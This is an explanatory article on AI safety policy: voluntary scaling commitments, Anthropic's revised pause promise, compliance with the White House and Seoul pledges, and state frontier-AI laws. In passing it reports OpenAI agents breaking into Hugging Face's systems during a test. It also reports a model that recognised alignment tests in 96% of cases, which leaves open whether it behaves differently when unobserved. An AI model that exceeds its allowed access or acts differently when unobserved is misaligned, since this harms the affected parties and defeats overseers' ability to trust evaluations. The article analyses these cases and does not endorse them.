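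Finally, modest requests can make people more willing to listen. Shlegeris's work depends on company staff hearing him out, and they would have less reason to if he wanted to close the company. Some people will also sign a modest statement but not a drastic one. In July 2026 employees of the leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI down. It didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one.

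Other signatories wanted much more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming explosion in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If the text had called for that slowdown, it would presumably have lost the signatories Wildeford described.

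### How an if-then commitment works

The most developed kind of voluntary measure is the if-then commitment, a promise to add specific safeguards if a model reaches a specific level of capability. Frontier safety policies consist largely of such promises. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up (training more capable models, usually with more computing power) until the protections improve.

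In practice a developer works through four steps:

1. It picks a danger and describes the capability that would make it real. This is the threshold.
2. It chooses a test that gives warning before a model reaches the threshold.
3. It decides which safeguards must be working by then.
4. It promises to stop if the model gets there before the safeguards do.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used biological and similar weapons as his example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The commitment takes effect when a model can walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. To test for this, a developer might ask two groups of volunteers without expert training to plan the steps on paper, one group with the model and the other with only the internet. Specialists grade the plans. If the group with the model does only slightly better, the developer carries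 on. If it does much better, the developer can't release the model without filters that stop ordinary users from getting this help, including users who try to trick the model, and security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model and removing the filters.

The test will rarely give a clear result, so a careful policy also has to specify what happens in doubtful cases. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for such weapons, but it switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

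Much of the appeal of a voluntary promise is that people who disagree about the danger can still agree to it. Someone who thinks a dangerous model is thirty years away gives up very little by promising to be careful with it, while someone who expects one next year gets a written promise that should soon take effect.

Voluntary policies are weak because the company writes the threshold, runs the test and can change the policy. One commenter on the early policies suggested a stricter promise, under which the company wouldn't cross a given line until it had published a new policy and given the public a fixed time to examine it. No policy at the time met that standard. Anthropic's came closest, since the company had promised to publish a new version before it scaled to the next level of danger, but the commenter didn't think it had promised the public any time for scrutiny. Whether companies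 have kept to their policies is a separate question.

### The scaling-policy debate of October 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and METR published an explanation of the idea. Within weeks, people who agreed that AI might kill everyone were arguing over whether such policies were a breakthrough or a distraction.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a scaling policy specifies in advance when a pause should end, which a demand for a simple pause leaves open. Supporters also hoped the policies would address the leading company's fear of being overtaken. If that company couldn't meet a safety requirement, its rivals would catch up but have to stop at the same point, which shouldn't be dangerous if the companies have chosen their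 thresholds well.

A company's voluntary policy only works if every rival has a similar one and obeys it, so Hubinger wanted governments to enforce these policies. A reader asked him what enforcement would look like, and whether a government could order a national pause when a model failed a test. The reader thought voluntary policies were clearly insufficient, because some companies wouldn't write any and competition would make it hard for the others to pause for more than a few months.

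Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and had helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, made the boldest claim for them. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* he argued that sufficiently good policies could reduce risk dramatically, perhaps tenfold. He expected strong signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before any catastrophe. Developers would then either manage the danger or stop once their protections were clearly inadequate. He also thought preliminary policies such as Anthropic's already helped by making protective work more urgent.

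In the discussion under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, one reader called the tenfold figure "wild" because much depends on how difficult the underlying problem turns out to be. Suppose the total risk is 20%, and half of it comes from futures in which making AI safe is so hard that no safeguard a company could build would be enough. A policy that removed all the risk in the easier futures would halve the total, to 10%. A tenfold reduction would require either that the hard futures account for no more than a tenth of the risk, or that the policy work in them too, which it could do only by making everyone stop for a long time.

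Christiano filled this gap in his reply to another objection, where he wrote that when he talked about a tenfold reduction, he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development". The best-known number in favour of scaling policies was therefore not an estimate of what voluntary policies could achieve. He had also written in the post itself that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, partly because they were unlikely to be universal.

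Karnofsky's *We're not ready* supported scaling policies while describing the pause he would choose if he could have it. He disclosed a financial interest through his marriage to Anthropic's president, and he later went to work there. His pause would cover general improvements to AI beyond the current state of the art, the manufacture of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and many advances in algorithms. It would end when people could see how to go somewhat further at negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before they went past that point. He thought it plausible that the pauses and the small steps between them should take decades or more in total, whereas the open letter that caused a stir in March had asked for six months.

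Simeon Campos, who led the French nonprofit SaferAI, criticized the policies in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He compared them with risk management in other dangerous industries, where a company is expected to state how much risk is acceptable and then show that it stays below that level. The scaling policies gave no such figure, and their thresholds were vague. He also objected to the name because it suggested that scaling was responsible before anyone had shown that it was. Another critic called the policies "safety-washing."

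All four men wanted legislation. Hubinger wanted governments to enforce scaling policies, Christiano and Karnofsky thought the policies would help bring about regulation, and Campos was afraid that politicians would accept them in place of something better. They disagreed about whether a voluntary policy makes a law more likely or gives everyone an excuse not to pass one. METR had written that it expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI", but readers had evidently missed this. One defender of the policies conceded that early descriptions, including METR's, should have emphasised the point more, and was inclined to agree that the policies needed a different name.

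Both sides turned out to be partly right. The voluntary policies did lead to a law, California's SB 53, the 2025 transparency law, which made the practice compulsory and which Anthropic supported. But the law has the defect that Campos complained about. Dispatches notes that developers may still devise their own safety standards under it and amend them when necessary, as long as they act in good faith and are open about it.

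### Is it dishonest to ask for less than one wants?

In the same month, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, made a harsher accusation in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They argued that many people in AI safety privately wanted a halt but publicly asked for something milder, and that this misled politicians and the public. Such people often said they didn't mention a halt because it lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that someone can propose in public without being dismissed as unthinkable. But a policy stays outside the window partly because nobody respectable mentions it, so it will remain there if every supporter waits for the others to go first.

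The usual defence is that advocates ask for what they can win. A trade union that wants a 10% rise but demands 5% isn't lying, because everyone in the negotiation understands that it wants more. Christiano and Karnofsky also had a more direct defence, because they had said what they wanted. Christiano wrote that very good scaling policies wouldn't eliminate the risk, and that a lasting, global and enforced pause that included hardware would reduce it further. He thought such a pause would be very costly and hard to achieve, so he didn't want it to be the only option under discussion. Anyone who read either man's post knew where he stood, so it was unfair to call them liars.

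The charge applies somewhat better to people who keep quiet. The employee who told Max Tegmark he was afraid to sign a call for a prohibition is one example, and Shlegeris has conceded that he can be blunter in private than in public. Still, keeping quiet for fear of losing a job is a much smaller fault than saying something false.

Advocates can also leave a false impression without lying. An employer negotiating with a union knows how bargaining works, but a minister who asks an AI expert for advice takes the answer as the expert's opinion. If the expert asks only for better testing, the minister, who hasn't read the forum post about a pause lasting decades, will reasonably conclude that better testing would be enough. One contributor to the debate about a pause argued that asking for one signals that the speaker is serious, and that it's very hard to explain to the public why somebody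 would warn of extinction without asking for one. An advocate can avoid most of this misunderstanding by taking about two sentences to say which policy they would prefer and why they are asking for a smaller one, though this may lose them the minister's attention.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, urged people, including those who work in policy, to say what they believe about the danger, loudly and often. He argued that listeners pick up on how a speaker feels. An official may take the risk of extinction seriously if an adviser treats it as an ordinary, sensible thing to worry about, but an adviser who is visibly embarrassed to mention it teaches the official that the subject is embarrassing.

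Soares relied heavily on his own conversations and on the reception of the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. This is weak evidence about officials in general, because those who agree to meet MIRI are probably more open to its views than those who don't. His advice is also narrower than it may sound, since someone who honestly thinks an audit law is the best policy can follow it by asking only for an audit law.

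The window has moved a good deal since then, but candour may not be the main reason. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Sam Altman said that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", he told a podcast afterwards, according to Axios. Amodei also gives recent events as his reason for changing course. People who had spoken plainly for years may have made it easier for the executives to say such things, but the executives did not say them until an incident prompted them to.

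Amodei's case also shows that a small request does not prove an advocate secretly wants more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He argues that the models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone significantly, so studying their dangers was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. A pause could still have given governments time to write laws, but if he believed his own argument, he asked for less in 2023 because he wanted less.

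### Anthropic's optional pause of June 2026

Dispatches reported that in June 2026 Anthropic's executives "proposed a mechanism that could enforce and monitor an optional pause or slowdown". The report is broadly right about the subject but misstates how far the company went.

Anthropic published the proposal in a blog post, *When AI builds itself*, on 4 June, a date confirmed in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In the post, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world would be better off if it were able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. They offered no mechanism for doing so and no plan for enforcement. The company's research institute would study the matter with others and help build systems that developers could use to verify that their rivals had stopped. If such systems existed, Anthropic expected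 that it would slow down or pause, provided that the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) accurately described the post as a proposal that the leading companies develop a coordinated way to pause.

Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a coordinated pause would be difficult. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and somebody would have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever cheats could take the lead. Countries have verified other agreements, such as the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic notes that the necessary trust and equipment took decades to build. A company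 could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark think this would mostly just change who is in front.

Reactions were mixed. The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall found the idea less far-fetched than it would have seemed not long before, while Sacks accused Anthropic of warning about the end of humanity and then racing ahead. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* reported that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said the company, with its stock market launch in mind, was promoting an option it didn't "actually plan to take". The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed the premise, citing the project's own research against the claim that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI.

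Marcus accuses Anthropic of wanting less than it talks about, the reverse of Leahy and Alfour's 2023 accusation that advocates secretly wanted more than they asked for. Amodei's statements partly support Marcus. Early in 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable, and in November, five months after the blog post, he wrote that he still thought stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". By "pacing" he means taking enough time to make each model safe while training continues.

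But in September Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun working with the evaluators. A company with no interest in slowing down would be unlikely to do this. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and the June post had said that such verification was missing. Anthropic seems to want a slowdown that also binds its competitors, and to have very little interest in a full stop.

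## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did, asking the public to trust a conditional promise. AI companies have made many promises since 2023, and some are now old enough to check. The leading developers have kept a fair share of them, especially those that were easy to keep, but have often published too little for outsiders to confirm the rest. Anthropic rewrote its most demanding promise before it had to keep it.

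### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all sixteen companies.

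The commitments were too loosely worded to grade directly. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for example, without saying what would count. So the researchers split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote criteria for each. A company got a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it met the criteria.

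Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and agreed on about 76% of them. For comparison, two people who each ticked half the boxes at random would agree on about 50%. The whole team discussed and settled the pairs the two researchers disagreed on. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The other ten companies averaged 41%, and Apple came last with 13%.

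OpenAI earned its 83% as follows:

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Indicators it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its dangers) | 3 of 3 | None |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 of 4 | None |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | None |
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 4 of 4 | None |
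| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | The model's limitations; its appropriate uses |
| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Empowering trust and safety teams |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand the technology |

That makes 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting has more than three times the weight of rewards for outsiders. If each commitment counted equally instead, OpenAI would score 85% and Microsoft would overtake Google for third place.

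The main limit of the method is that it counts only published evidence. OpenAI got no point for insider threats because the researchers found no published evidence of a programme to catch employees who steal from it, though it may well have had one. A zero therefore doesn't prove that a company failed to act. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting.

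Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The average is 23% in the detailed table, which gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it zero.) Companies have good reason to withhold some details, since a precise description of their security would help attackers. But Anthropic earned a point just for disclosing that it had an insider-risk programme, which would be of little use to a thief.

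The 34% average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward that nobody has heard of won't attract many reports. Red-teaming averaged 35%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk on the list. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

Some scores are too generous. The average score for watermarking was 92%, largely because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

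The scores also can't show whether a company did anything it wouldn't have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report within about six months saying what they changed. On that schedule, the first reports from the companies that signed the September 2026 accord with President Trump would be due at the end of March 2027.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised that before the next summit, in France, they would publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Each company had to say when a severe risk would become intolerable and how it would keep the risk below that level. The White House commitments contained no promise to stop, but in the Seoul text, quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*,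 the companies agreed to "not develop or deploy" a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

The deadline was 10 February 2025. By March, ten of the sixteen had published a policy, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI's was still a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing that METR counted. Of four companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia had a policy, and 01.AI and Minimax didn't.

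Publishing a document was only part of the promise. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen companies had not kept the whole promise. Its examples included Mistral, as well as Meta and xAI, which had both published something.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, still counted the same twelve companies with policies. Nine policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development, but only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies were original signatories, so a year and a half after Seoul, only six of the sixteen had a written policy that covered both parts of the promise to stop. These counts show little about how firm each policy was, because METR recorded whether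 a condition was present and a vague one could count.

Broader assessments have also been unflattering. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, the highest grade was a C+, which Anthropic and OpenAI shared. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, but a panel of outside experts does the grading. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act and American rules for medical devices. Rost considers the voluntary commitments of frontier developers the weakest institutional design of the six, but also the one that governs the most capable systems. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgments.

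### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without details of its safety testing, and did not publish a safety report until weeks later. TIME reported that on 29 August PauseAI's British branch released an open letter in which 60 parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of violating its international pledges. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) also covers the letter. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 parliamentarians and includes a statement from Baroness Kidron that "voluntary safety promises only work if they're transparent".

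Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul. It said outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

Both sides could be right about the facts, because the letter was mainly about publication and the reply was mainly about testing. The Seoul commitments called for openness towards outsiders but set no deadline for the safety report on each new model, so it's difficult to prove that Google breached their wording. Still, people read a safety report partly to decide whether to use a model or object to its release, and they had been using this model for weeks by the time Google published its report, so the parliamentarians had a good complaint about the spirit of the promise.

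### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage. Anthropic later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

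Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund confirm this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, but note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Strong protection against theft by hostile states, for example, moved to the second group.

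Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
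- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of safety and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" is a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped double the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled pace.

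None of the three commitments requires Anthropic to stop if several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which is the situation people usually have in mind when they worry about a race. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and it amended the policy in April 2026 to make this clearer, according to its update log (Anthropic, 2026). In the current version, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases the commitments don't cover. So the policy no longer includes a general duty to pause. It requires Anthropic to delay in two narrow cases and otherwise leaves it free to pause, as any company is without a policy.

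### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It commissioned a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Governments had also done less than it hoped. And the strongest level of security, against the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible", according to a study by the research organisation RAND.

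The central reason was competition. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, it would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a personal account of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Meeting the requirements in time would have meant a pause or something close to it, possibly for years. He argues that staff deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold therefore had a strong reason to find that it hadn't. He would rather they report a high risk honestly than understate it for convenience.

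This is a serious problem, but it affects any rule that costs a company money. Companies also have a reason to find that their factories are clean, and the usual remedy is to have someone else take the measurements. Anthropic's new policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version, or if the trust that oversees the company asks for a review. Anthropic has said it is already running pilot reviews. Until outside review is routine, the company will in effect be grading its own homework, as Williams and Freund put it.

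### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it was. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. He also says he never thought unilateral commitments were a good idea and has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

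In the policy's defence, the published text had made the promise to pause conditional from the beginning. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened the exception to cover cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make a case to the US government for regulation.

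But the exception was in a footnote, and most people don't read footnotes. Anthropic also kept the right to change the whole policy, and one critic objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Anthropic did nothing wrong by its own rules, but people who took jobs there or defended it to others because they believed it would stop have better grounds for complaint.

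Another reader questioned whether it's safer for a careful company to keep up. The reader argued that companies aren't careful by nature, and that one that speeds up to match a careless rival has stopped being careful. That goes a little far, since two companies can move at the same speed and take different precautions. But the objection does mean that Anthropic has to show what it achieves by being at the front, and the new risk reports should make that easier to judge.

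Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to support it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They prefer a weaker but honest policy to a strict one that the company would abandon under pressure. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports.

### Smaller revisions and clauses about rivals

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some of the smaller changes strengthened the policy and others weakened it. In 2024 the company admitted to finishing one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing had made the tests worse. In May 2025 it put its next security standard into force and excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves the standard had to stop. In April 2026 it gave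 its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. In July it stopped requiring that every employee with regular clearance see an unredacted report, and required only that at least 200 employees see it.

Anthropic's competitors also have policies that make some safeguards depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own protection stronger than the other developer's. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, says its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Google's reason, much like Anthropic's, is that some safeguards do society little good if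 only one company has them.

The idea came from supporters of these policies. In 2023 METR suggested that developers leave themselves some flexibility in case others rushed ahead, but it wanted any company that used the exception to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. METR presumably asked for this because it would be painful to admit.

A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival does makes sense for each company, but it is dangerous when several adopt it. If three developers may each relax when a fourth does, the least careful company can weaken everyone's safeguards. All three promised at Seoul to stop if they couldn't keep risks below their thresholds, with no exception for careless rivals.

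### What the companies have done well

The clearest success for a written promise is Anthropic's defence against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. Its policy required strong protection once the company could no longer rule out that a model would give such help. Its researchers built classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous exchanges. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have achieved this level of protection without something like the policy. He isn't a neutral witness, but his account is specific. Teams across the company had to build the filters into their products, deal with complaints from customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. They might well have put this work off if nobody had promised it.

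Testing by government institutes also followed, at least in part, from earlier promises. The White House signatories had agreed to use independent experts for red-teaming and to work towards sharing information with governments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models, and they were the only two of the sixteen to earn the point for sharing information with government. Such testing has continued, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that the institute examined before its release. In 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic gave the institute access as promised, but the institute can't be sure that the model behaves the same way when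 it thinks nobody is testing it.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, and METR listed no frontier safety policy for it. It still removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That was still far above the previous model's 33%, but Moonshot gave up some capability that customers might have paid for. It did so before publishing the weights, after which it could no longer control who used the model or how.

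The most recent case resulted partly from a promise. On 5 December 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms.

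Both companies had promised in 2023 to test their models for cyber capabilities and to work towards telling governments about dangerous ones, so the testing and the early warning fit those commitments well. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments required them to keep a mathematical discovery secret, but they chose to, and gave up the credit researchers normally get for publishing first.

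## Why do other advocates want safety required by law?

The main argument for requiring safety by law is that a company that keeps an expensive promise can fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic gave competition as its central reason for dropping its promise to pause. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when competition causes such promises to fail.

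### When a promise fails

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. Each pair of numbers below gives A's result, then B's. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for that developer.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. Going fast is better for A by 1 in both cases. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

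A promise doesn't help, because it doesn't change the numbers. Even if A completely believes B's promise to be careful, A still does better by going fast.

Now suppose a law takes 2 from any developer that goes fast:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A is fast | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

With the fine, A does better by being careful whatever B does (3 rather than 2 if B is careful, 1 rather than 0 if B is not). The same is true for B, so both are careful, each gets 3, and neither pays the fine. Each does better than it did without the law, so a developer can sincerely ask for a law that restricts it. Any fine above 1 would work if the authorities caught every offender. If they don't, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed 1, so a fine of 2 works only if they catch more than half of offenders.

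The law also has to bind both developers. If only A faces the fine, A will be careful, but B can still get 4 by going fast. A then gets 1, which is less than the 2 it got without a law.

A promise can be enough if racing alone is less attractive, perhaps because a company that causes a disaster would suffer from it along with everyone else. Let two careful developers get 4 each and a lone fast one get 3, with the other numbers as in the first table:

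| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A is fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does. If A thinks B will be careful with probability $p$, being careful is better for A when

$4p + 1(1-p) > 3p + 2(1-p)$,

which simplifies to $p > 1/2$. A promise therefore suffices if each company thinks the other is more likely than not to keep it.

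A voluntary agreement to go slowly is harder to sustain as more companies join. Suppose that one fast rival is enough to spoil the result, and that each rival independently has an 80% chance of keeping its word. With three rivals, the chance that they all keep it is 51%, which is just high enough for a company that cares only about its own result to go slowly too. With four, the chance falls to 41%, and that company does better by going fast.

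It's hard to tell which game the real developers are playing. Anthropic said it expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did. A company in the second game would say that, but so might a company in the first, which would gain if its rivals believed the statement and slowed down. The difference matters for policy because companies in the second game mainly need a way to check on one another, while those in the first also need penalties.

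### The people who aren't playing

The tables include only the two companies. An executive might reasonably accept a small chance of disaster in return for an enormous profit, but most of the people who would die never agreed to the risk and wouldn't share the profit. People who distrust a car maker can buy a different car, but they can't opt out of a pandemic that an AI system helped to start. So even companies in the second game may take less care than the public would want, because each weighs only its own losses.

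These advocates also want legislators to decide how much risk is acceptable, because voters can remove a legislator who gets this wrong but can't remove a chief executive.

Daniel Didech, who spoke for Illinois's AI safety law at its signing, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. He said governments had adopted safeguards for each of them instead of banning them or leaving them alone. The comparison is partly fair, but regulators learned much of what they know about cars and aeroplanes from crashes, and people who fear extinction from AI don't expect a chance to learn from that kind of failure.

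California's legislators had a more modest reason. In the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), they acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislators used nearly the same words in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

### What the law requires now

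California, New York and Illinois define "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" almost identically. A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

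The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (in effect a frontier safety policy), follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. They also have to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can penalise developers that break their own frameworks.

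| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
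| Distinctive features | Protection for whistleblowers | A new state office, in a department that can write further rules | Annual independent audits; protection for whistleblowers |

In all three states the deadline shrinks to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

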